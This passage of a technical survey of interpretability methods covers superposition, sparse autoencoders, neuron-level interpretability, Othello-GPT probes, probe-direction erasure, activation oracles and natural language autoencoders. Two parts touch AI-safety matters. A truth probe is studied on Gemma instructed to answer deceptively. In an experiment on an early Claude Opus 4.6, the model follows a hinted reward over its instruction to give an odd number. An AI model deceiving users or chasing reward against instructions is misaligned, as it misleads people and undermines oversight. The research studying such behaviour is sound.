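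where M describes the leakage. The 50 neurons lowered the error by fitting the second term. The advantage grew with the size of M, at least while M was small, and vanished when the researchers removed it. They also trained a network with the leakage and then continued training without it. The error immediately rose to the level of the simple solution or above.

In 2026, another team removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of each error instead of the square. Suppose a network can get one output right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The average squared error is 0.5 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, so squared error favours ignoring one input. The average fourth power is 0.5 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, so it favours sharing the neurons. Consistent with this, the networks trained on squared error learned half of the functions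 and ignored the rest, while those trained on the fourth power learned all 100 about equally well.

In the second kind of network, each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to about a dozen combinations. The output layer recognises the combinations. To test this, the researchers moved one input's activation strengths onto another input's neurons, and the output matched the input that normally activates those neurons, not the one that supplied the strengths. A simplified network that kept the combinations but set all its weights using three numbers had an error only 13% higher than the trained one.

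So training can produce computation in superposition, although here it took an unusual loss and an average of only two active inputs. The solution resembles one constructed by hand in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) for a network that computes the logical AND of every pair of features. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit proved that, for a broad class of problems, the number of neurons needed to compute m features in superposition is at least proportional to √(m log m). Computing 100 times as many features raises this lower bound more than tenfold.

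### Decoders without a target

Like the decoders that rebuild a network's input, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that expands a layer's activations h into a longer list f, most of which should be zero, and rebuilds h from that list:

f = ReLU(Ah + a)

ĥ = Df + d

A common training loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, where λ sets the penalty for using many entries of f at once. Each column of D is a candidate feature direction. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate an entry of f and try to name what those inputs have in common.

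Neither part of the loss depends on what the network does with its activations, so an SAE can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Random weights give each word in a text its own random direction, and in a wide layer these directions barely overlap. An SAE can find these directions and return interpretable features that reflect the text rather than anything the network learned. In 2025, researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and an automated method rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. Interpretable SAE features, like good probe scores, therefore need to be compared with a baseline from an untrained network.

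An SAE can also give the wrong values when features are active together. In the three-feature layer, an SAE with the right directions outputs 1 for a feature that is active alone, but 0.5 for each of two features that are active together. Better weights can't fix this, because each entry of f is a single weighted sum followed by a ReLU. A slower method that searches for the smallest set of values that reproduces each example's activations would correctly find 1 and 1.

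Even the search fails when two units represent five features spaced 72° apart. Features 1 and 3 lie on either side of feature 2. When both are fully active, their sum is identical to feature 2 at 62% strength, so the search would return feature 2 alone.

Linear probes have trouble with the same layer. Suppose a probe for feature 1 is trained only on features in isolation. It can be perfect on these, because feature 1 has a value of 1 along its own direction and no other feature has a value above 0.31. But no linear probe can also classify every new pair correctly. The activations for "1 and 3" and "1 and 4", which should both get a "yes", average to a point 0.19 along feature 1's direction. That point lies between the activations for no features, at 0, and the average of the activations for feature 2 and feature 5, at 0.31. The probe should answer "no" for no features, for feature 2 and for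 feature 5, but a linear score can't be positive at a point between two others where it is negative. Perfect accuracy on features in isolation is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on combinations it wasn't trained on.

### The case for reading single neurons

If neurons already correspond to features, searching for other directions is unnecessary. An activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons. The residual stream of a transformer has no such function, so rotating its coordinates and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would not change the model's behavior.

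In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in MLPs with known tasks. They drew 60-number inputs from 25 clusters. Each cluster had one direction that identified it and a second that determined the target within it. The MLPs had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and never received the cluster labels.

The researchers counted a neuron as specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely along the two directions of a single cluster. They then checked how much of the neuron's squared activation came from that cluster. They ignored neurons that contributed almost nothing to the output. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU, while ReGLU and SwiGLU multiply two weighted sums after applying a nonlinear function to one of them.

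| Activation function | Specialised neurons | Share of these that respond mostly to their own cluster | Neurons that meet both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 72% | 41% |

Randomly reoriented weights produced practically no specialised neurons, so the specialisation came from training. Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that under simplified conditions, with very small starting weights, each neuron in a ReLU network aligns early in training with one cluster, determined by the neuron's random starting direction. By their formula, 196 neurons are enough to cover all 25 clusters with 99% probability.

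This is good evidence that MLPs can develop single-purpose neurons without being instructed to, but it reveals little about superposition. The network had more than 160 neurons per cluster, so it did not have to share them. Even so, only about a tenth of the ReLU neurons that mattered met both conditions.

Large language models are a harder test, because they presumably represent far more features than they have neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) went further and argued that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of those examples.

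Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately, and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In this account, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have expanded from one idea, whereas superposition would predict arbitrary mixtures. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all.

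The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. People can often find a theme in a list of inputs, and "do it yourself" looks unrelated to "iy" until someone explains the history. A stricter test is whether a neuron's description predicts its activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a second model written descriptions of neurons, and it could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage rather than in random text. They also switched neurons off and replaced their activations with ones simulated from the descriptions. For strong activations, the replacements repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

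Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those MLPs to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. The share of neurons that had to stay on fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. Even if each neuron is understood, following that many at once may not be feasible.

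The reply also found a weakness in measurements of how selective neurons are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons responded strongly to only a few kinds of token partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of the AI company Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks like an arbitrary mixture, but it adds "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This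 figure would not count a neuron that contributed different concepts on different occasions. Single facts also usually depended on many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact.

These results don't rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, but Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat neurons as mixtures of features. They also describe a problem that clean neurons wouldn't solve. When components pass information through a crowded residual stream, the weights can show a strong connection between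 two components that never interact on real text.

A single neuron has one advantage over a probe for detecting a particular property, because it doesn't have to be fitted to labels and so can't learn to compute the property itself. Choosing the best of many thousands of neurons can still produce a lucky match, though. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers may have combined information that the model spreads over many neurons, or they may have learned part of the task from the labels.

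## Othello and other sequence tasks: testing whether a decoded feature is used

Researchers test whether a network uses what a probe reads by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The best-known experiments of this kind involve Othello, a board game played on an 8 × 8 grid. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the colours on the board.

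Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network learned to predict each move from the earlier ones, which it received as symbols for the 60 squares where players can place a disc. Its input did not include the rules or the board.

After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without one of the four opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. On games that this copy had never seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

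### Linear probes fail and MLP probes succeed

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the error rates at the best layer. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Training the network barely improved the linear probe but made the MLP probe almost perfect. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

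Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) both warn that the MLP probe may itself have computed the board. The probe's poor performance on the untrained network is some evidence against this, since a probe that could easily work out the board from a record of the moves should have done well there too. But random layers may make the moves harder to recover, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

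### Editing the board inside the network

The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations x until the probe reported a board with one square changed:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's error measured against the changed board, and α is the step size. They repeated the edit in every layer from the middle of the network onwards, because later layers also use activations that the edit hasn't changed. In one example, they changed a disc's colour in one layer, and the probe decoded the original colour from the next.

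If the changed board has N legal moves, the network's N highest-rated moves should be exactly those. The researchers counted as errors the legal moves missing from this list and the illegal ones included in it. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach.

The network's remaining layers produced these predictions, so the probe can't have computed them. Random damage to the activations also wouldn't produce the legal moves of one particular board, especially an impossible one.

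### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but changed the labels. Their linear probes predicted whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes were 99.6% accurate with these labels, up from 75.0% with black and white. In the same comparison, the MLP probe for black and white reached 98.7%.

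The exclusive-or example explains the difference.

| Player to move | Disc is | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

A disc's colour is the exclusive or of whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to the player to move. If a layer represents these two features along separate directions, a linear probe can read either one but can't combine them into a colour. An MLP probe can combine them with only a couple of hidden units per square.

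The linear probe's score also fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty. A probe that identified all of these but did no better than chance on the colour of the other 47% would be right 76.5% of the time. This is close to the scores that Nanda and colleagues (75.0%) and Li and colleagues (79.6%) found.

The failed linear probe therefore showed only that black and white were the wrong labels for a linear readout. The MLP probe's success showed that the activations determine the board, but the probe itself had to combine ownership with the turn to get each disc's colour. It didn't have to do the harder step of working out which discs had flipped. In the dispute over probe size, this case supports trying both kinds, since the MLP probe detected information that the first linear probe missed, and a later linear probe for ownership showed how that information was represented.

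Nanda and colleagues could also edit the model's representation of the board much more simply, by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations in each layer. They added the "empty" direction to remove a disc.

| Intervention | Errors when changing a disc's owner | Errors when removing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Editing with the MLP probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
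| Adding a linear direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Some evidence for the mine/yours coding doesn't depend on a probe. Certain attention heads attend only to every second move, so they gather either the current player's moves or the opponent's. The network also linearly encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs lowered the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so this information also affects the predictions.

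The untrained-network baseline in this study is less convincing, because the linear probe was probably poorly fitted. Its accuracy on random weights was only 34–37%, well below the 53% it would get by always predicting "empty". Li and colleagues' linear probe got 73% on an untrained network, although its labels were black and white.

### How the Othello evidence has held up

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found nearly the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the later ones. A linear probe also worked on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

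However, part of the board can be predicted without working out any flips. Garg's baseline for these probes was a board on which discs never change colour, so a probe's accuracy above this baseline measures what the network has computed about flips. By this measure, the evidence that the network tracks the board is strongest for the labels "mine" and "yours". Garg fitted the probes on fewer positions than the original work did, so their accuracies are lower bounds.

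Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often became readable in an earlier layer than the complete board. This remained true when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal. The usual account, later summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), is therefore incomplete. In that account, the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves.

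Editing the board still worked late in a game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so the network may have a simpler rule for those positions. It seems to use the board alongside some other method.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether a network that has learned Othello uses the board when it learns something new. The researchers fine-tuned several models on small datasets with randomly generated outputs, then checked whether the models' predictions on other move lists depended on the board. A model that uses the board this way should give the same output for two move lists that lead to the same board. The models had predicted legal moves nearly all the time, but they did poorly on this test.

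This counts against the broader claim that Othello-GPT has learned a model of the game that it can apply to any task. It doesn't contradict the results of the interventions, which test whether the original network uses the board to predict moves.

The right labels may also differ between games. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a transformer trained on Sudoku, in which each digit must appear once in every row, column and box. Othello-GPT represents its board square by square, but the Sudoku network organised its representation around these groups of cells, so square-by-square labels like those used for Othello would have been wrong for Sudoku.

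### Removing one direction leaves copies behind

The Othello edits set a square to a new value. Many studies instead delete the direction that a probe found and measure how much worse the network does at its task. If w is the direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − (h·w)w

When researchers edit a hidden layer to remove information, they usually take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the network needs that information, and little or no drop as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the edit usually doesn't remove the information.

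Jiang's example has two units that both hold the same yes-or-no value y, so h = (y, y). If the probe reads only the first unit, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a newly fitted one reads y perfectly from the second unit. The network's accuracy collapses if it uses the first unit and stays the same if it uses the second.

To see whether this happens in trained networks, Jiang used three tasks in which a network has to keep track of something along a sequence:

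- Parity: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- Permutations: how three objects are arranged after a series of shuffles, with six possible answers.
- Brackets: how many brackets are currently open, up to ten.

The networks had four layers with 128 activations per position. They included transformers, two older kinds of recurrent network (LSTM and GRU), and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that also updates a running state. Jiang trained each one from four random starts, which gave 60 networks.

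After deleting one direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to what remained. In 58 of the 60 networks, its accuracy was within two percentage points of the original. On the bracket task, deleting the direction cost the transformer close to a third of its task accuracy, but the new probe was still perfect. On parity and permutations, the main results put the loss at 4.9% or less, which would normally suggest that the networks didn't need the information. (An appendix gives larger losses, 19% and 32%, for Mamba and the transformer on parity.)

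### Erasing everything that a linear probe can find

Jiang then used a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection. It fits a probe, deletes that probe's direction, and fits another probe to what remains, repeating until no linear probe beats chance or it has deleted a set number of directions (100 in the small networks). Deleting so many directions could damage a network whatever they contained, so Jiang also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

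The table shows the transformers' results. The loss is the share of their above-chance accuracy that disappeared.

| Task | Average number of directions deleted | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 96 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Permutations | 96 | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Brackets | 32 | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Brackets | 100 | 93.2% | 58.6% |

Across the five kinds of network, the loss on parity and permutations was 78–98% in nine of ten cases, while deleting random directions caused a loss of at most 3.9%. The last row shows why the control matters. The loss there was 93.2%, but deleting 100 random directions caused nearly two-thirds as much. At 32 directions, the two losses are easy to tell apart.

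The parity and permutation results were close to guaranteed, because Jiang usually tested the last layer in these networks and the probe's target was the quantity the network had to output. The output layer must have been reading it from there. This strengthens the case against deleting a single direction as a test, since that test suggested the networks hardly needed information they were certainly using. The bracket results come from earlier layers, so they are more informative about necessity in general.

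One Mamba network trained on parity doesn't fit the pattern. After Jiang deleted 23 directions from its last layer, a new probe was right 51.4% of the time, about chance, yet the network did its task as well as before. Little more than a normalisation step and the output layer should follow that layer. Either the normalisation made the answer linearly readable again or the new probe missed something that the output layer could still use. So even when a new probe fails, that doesn't prove the information is gone.

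Jiang repeated the test on two small pretrained language models, fine-tuned on the same kinds of task. On parity, erasure removed 71% of Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy and 89% of Mamba-130M's, while erasing random directions removed about 2% and 1%. But the erasure was usually incomplete, even when up to 256 directions could be erased. The probe's accuracy fell to chance in only four of 16 fine-tuned models.

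A probe may do best at one layer while deleting its direction does the most damage at another. On the bracket task, the probe for Pythia-160M did best at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

Jiang's method erases only what a linear probe can decode, so information encoded nonlinearly may survive. Jiang also notes that erasure shows which information a network needs, but not where the computation happens.

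The criticism applies less to the Othello interventions. Adding a direction can show that it controls the output even if other copies of the information exist, provided the change is specific enough. The intervention can't show that the network has no other way to find legal moves, and the late-game results suggest that it has one.

### What the probe reads and what moves the answer

A probe on a language model combines many features, and some may matter more to the model's answers than others. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the features that matter more from the rest, using a probe for whether a statement is true.

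They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements with instructions to answer deceptively, and the model answered "True" or "False". The probe was a single direction w in layer 20, and it ranked a true statement above a false one 98% of the time. To divide this direction into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, each with its own direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ for each statement. The probe's reading is then approximately

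w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

They ranked the features once by alignment with the probe (the size of w·dᵢ) and once by the gradient, which estimates how much a slight change in a feature's activation would shift the model's output toward "True" or "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings had 22 in common, which is nine times as many as chance would produce but still a small minority.

The researchers then compared three groups of equal size: features near the top of both rankings, features near the top of the probe's ranking only, and random features. They removed each group by subtracting its features' contributions, fᵢdᵢ, from the activations, then let the model continue.

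Removing the shared features flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random ones 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips didn't come from a general breakdown. The gap was narrower when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

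Another comparison complicates the paper's title. Each row of the table shows the effect of removing 16 features, and the last column gives the relative change in the probe's own reading.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe, counting activation | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
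| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's reading, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 2 adds 0.6. Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in the top row by their contribution to the probe's reading, without using the model's answers. These features changed both the reading and the answers the most. In this experiment, the features that contributed most to the probe's reading did affect the model's behaviour, and the mistake was to identify them from the probe's weights alone.

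Deleting the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers. By Jiang's argument, we can't conclude from the unchanged 81.9% that the model can answer without the information, because other directions may still hold copies of it.

In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True". The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips didn't make the model more honest. The features push the model towards "True", but the experiment doesn't show that they are part of a general mechanism for deception. The main results also come from one layer of one model.

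### Training can change the readout

Whether a model uses information can also change while the information stays readable. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six language models before and after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The models had to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock compared their answers with linear probes, using the measure

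d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

Here z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means chance performance, and a negative value means the model tends to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

The probes' median d′ was 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' answers to the same plain prompt was far lower, between −1.01 and 0.68 after post-training. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average. For Gemma 3 12B on textbook summaries, it fell from 1.64 to 0.68, so the chance of ranking an AI text above a human one fell from 88% to 68%.

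A baseline classifier that only counted words and word pairs in the raw text had a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, higher than the typical probe. The probes may therefore have picked up ordinary differences in style rather than anything the models represent as authorship. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on newspaper articles to the chat messages, it usually ranked them the wrong way round. The results show that the models didn't make good use of cues available to them, but are weaker evidence that the models "knew" who had written the texts.

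Probes decoded the truth of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers didn't reflect it. Post-training improved these answers, so it can connect a model's judgments to decodable information as well as disconnect them from it.

Laubrock also copied activations between versions of the same model to find where the change happened. On textbook summaries, copying the activations for the text itself from the middle layers onwards did not transfer the change in the answers, but copying those for the words after the text did. The model processes the question and prepares its answer at those later words.

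In a separate experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who had written a news text. The added examples improved the answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, where the answers followed the probe Laubrock had trained on news in the original base model. Probes on the text changed little, so a small amount of training changed the answers mainly by changing how the model used information it already had.

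## Language models that describe activations in words

Each of Laubrock's probes answered one question, such as whether an AI had written a text. A language model that took activations as input could answer many questions about a layer, including new ones. But it would also have its own knowledge and ability to reason, so it would be much harder than with an MLP probe to tell how much of an answer came from the activations.

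### Training on planted answers

*LatentQA* introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. Training requires examples with known answers, and nobody has a list of activations and their meanings, so the researchers gave a model instructions that determined the answers, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained a decoder, usually a copy of the same model, to answer questions about those activations, such as what tone the assistant uses.

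In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. They added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets and a task that needs no labels, in which the decoder predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it receives. They call the trained decoder an activation oracle.

The oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder for each recorded activation vector v. After the oracle's second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add v to the activations h at its placeholder:

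h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

‖h‖ is the length of h. Vectors from different layers can differ greatly in length, so the formula rescales v to the length of h. If h has a length of 10 and v has a length of 300, the formula divides v by 30.

One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle was trained only on the original Gemma, so apart from lucky guesses, its correct answers must have come from the activations.

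### When the prompt is enough

Most tests of such decoders are less strict. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether decoders reveal anything that a person couldn't learn from the prompt. The first test used a standard set of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. The decoder received the activations for the country's name, and the baseline, an ordinary copy of the model, received the name itself. The paper also tested Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a copy of the model that has had no extra training.

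| Method | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder trained on LatentQA data | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model, text only | 64% | 68% |

The decoders did no better than the text-only baseline. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from Llama's activations and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. The ordinary Llama averaged 64% over the six kinds of question, compared with 61% for the trained decoder on the same layer. A decoder could therefore succeed by working out the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

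To separate what the two models had learned, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target model, Llama, on biographies of invented people and left the trained decoder unchanged. The decoder named the right country 72% of the time when the details fitted stereotypes suggested by the people's names, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the details among the people. With made-up names and details, it answered every question incorrectly. The researchers also did the reverse, training the decoder but not the target model on the invented biographies, and the decoder got up to 45% of the answers right.

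This last result is the most damaging, because a faithful decoder should have recovered nothing. The zeros are harder to interpret, because the facts may not have been easy to read from the target's activations. In a related experiment with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 25%. Broader training may also help, since Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles recovered biographical facts that fine-tuning had put into a model.

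### A round trip instead of labels

An oracle also needs a question, and the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewording could move their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. Their main method, developed at Anthropic, has no questions and no labelled activations. One copy of the target model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector h into a description z. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, turns z back into a vector. Training minimises the average of

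‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

They report the share of variance that the reconstructions recover, which is the R² of the whole vector.

This loss doesn't require the description to mean anything to a person. In some early runs, the text became garbled while R² went up. Training therefore starts with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a snippet of text and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. The two copies learn to convert between these lists and the real activations, which gives an R² of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then makes descriptions with a low reconstruction error more likely, and a penalty keeps the writing close to its initial style. For three Claude models, R² reached 0.6 to 0.8.

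Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered R² only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to have developed a private code. But some descriptions contain false claims. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The rate of such claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They recommend giving more weight to these themes and recurring claims when reading the descriptions.

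An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

### Identifying an activation without reporting the answer

Another researcher's independent experiment on the middle layer of Qwen3-8B shows what this kind of training can miss. It similarly used a decoder to describe activations in words and an encoder to rebuild them from the descriptions. The researcher first trained the decoder on about 50,000 labelled examples. In 4,000 further steps, the decoder wrote four descriptions of each activation, and training favoured those from which the encoder could best rebuild the activation's direction. The cosine similarity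 between original and reconstruction, where 1 means the same direction, reached about 0.8.

As a check, the researcher turned 1,000 activations into text and back. The original nearest to each reconstructed activation was the correct one in 95.7% of cases. But when Qwen was given expressions such as "4 * 7 = ", the descriptions mostly contained common numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15, regardless of the answer. A linear probe at the same position identified the first digit of the answer with 100% accuracy on problems of medium difficulty.

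These results are compatible because identifying one activation among 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, which the topic and wording of the surrounding text can supply. Omitting the answer from the description also has little effect on the loss. If the part of an activation that depends on the answer accounts for 1% of the variance, leaving it out lowers R² by at most 0.01. A linear probe is trained only to predict the answer, so it can give that part a large weight.

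The probe may have done some of the arithmetic, as it can with a carry. A product ab is at least t exactly when log a + log b ≥ log t. If the layer has a separate direction for each possible factor, a linear probe can compute log a + log b as a weighted sum, and comparing that sum with log 20, log 30 and so on gives the first digit of any two-digit product. Even if the probe did this, the layer held enough information to determine the digit, and the decoder's output didn't include it.

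The decoder's training also limited what its descriptions included. Its accuracy at distinguishing languages was close to chance (51–55%) until the researcher added multilingual text to its training data, which raised it to 79–86%. So when a description omits a detail, that is weak evidence that the layer doesn't encode that detail.

A decoder's description can also include information that the activations don't contain. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the decoder described Sarah giving away marbles. It had recovered the structure of the story and guessed the rest, much as an image decoder replaces lost details with typical ones. If a decoder also recovers the numbers, it can solve the problem while writing the description, which will then include the solution even if Qwen hasn't computed it yet.

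Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, turn this into a general objection. Suppose a description links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the claim about the decision could be false without affecting the reconstruction score.

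Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested which claims matter by deleting them one at a time. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error most, but deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that claims help the reconstructor by being close to the right topic, and that truth helps only to the extent that true claims tend to be closer. They also note that every deleted claim was about the text, not about what the model was doing with it. The flat rate of false claims supports their reading.

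The developers treat descriptions as hypotheses and test them by other means, including intervention. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description for one token, passed the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. This produced more odd answers than a random change of the same kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the activation influences the choice, but could equally represent the instructions in the prompt rather than a belief. This seems right, though the intervention still rules out that the description was irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

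### How does Qwen multiply?

Anthropic also released autoencoders for open models. Another researcher used the one for layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B to try to find out how the model multiplies. Qwen writes its answer one digit at a time. For 7 × 24 = 168, the autoencoder's description of the activations before each digit contained a different multiplication problem.

| Next digit | Problem in the description |
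|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 12 = 108 |
| 6 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| 8 | 12 × 14 = 168 |

The substitute answers had the right digit in the right place in 90.5% of the cases tested, compared with 15% when the researcher shuffled the descriptions. The pattern looks like an algorithm that finds an easier problem for each digit.

If Qwen worked this way, changing the digit in the description and putting the reconstructed activations into the model should change its output. It produced the intended digit only about 5% of the time. A linear probe on layer 20 was right just 50.8% of the time, so the verbaliser may have finished the calculation itself. (The right digit was among the probe's top three guesses in 90% of cases, which would leave little to finish.)

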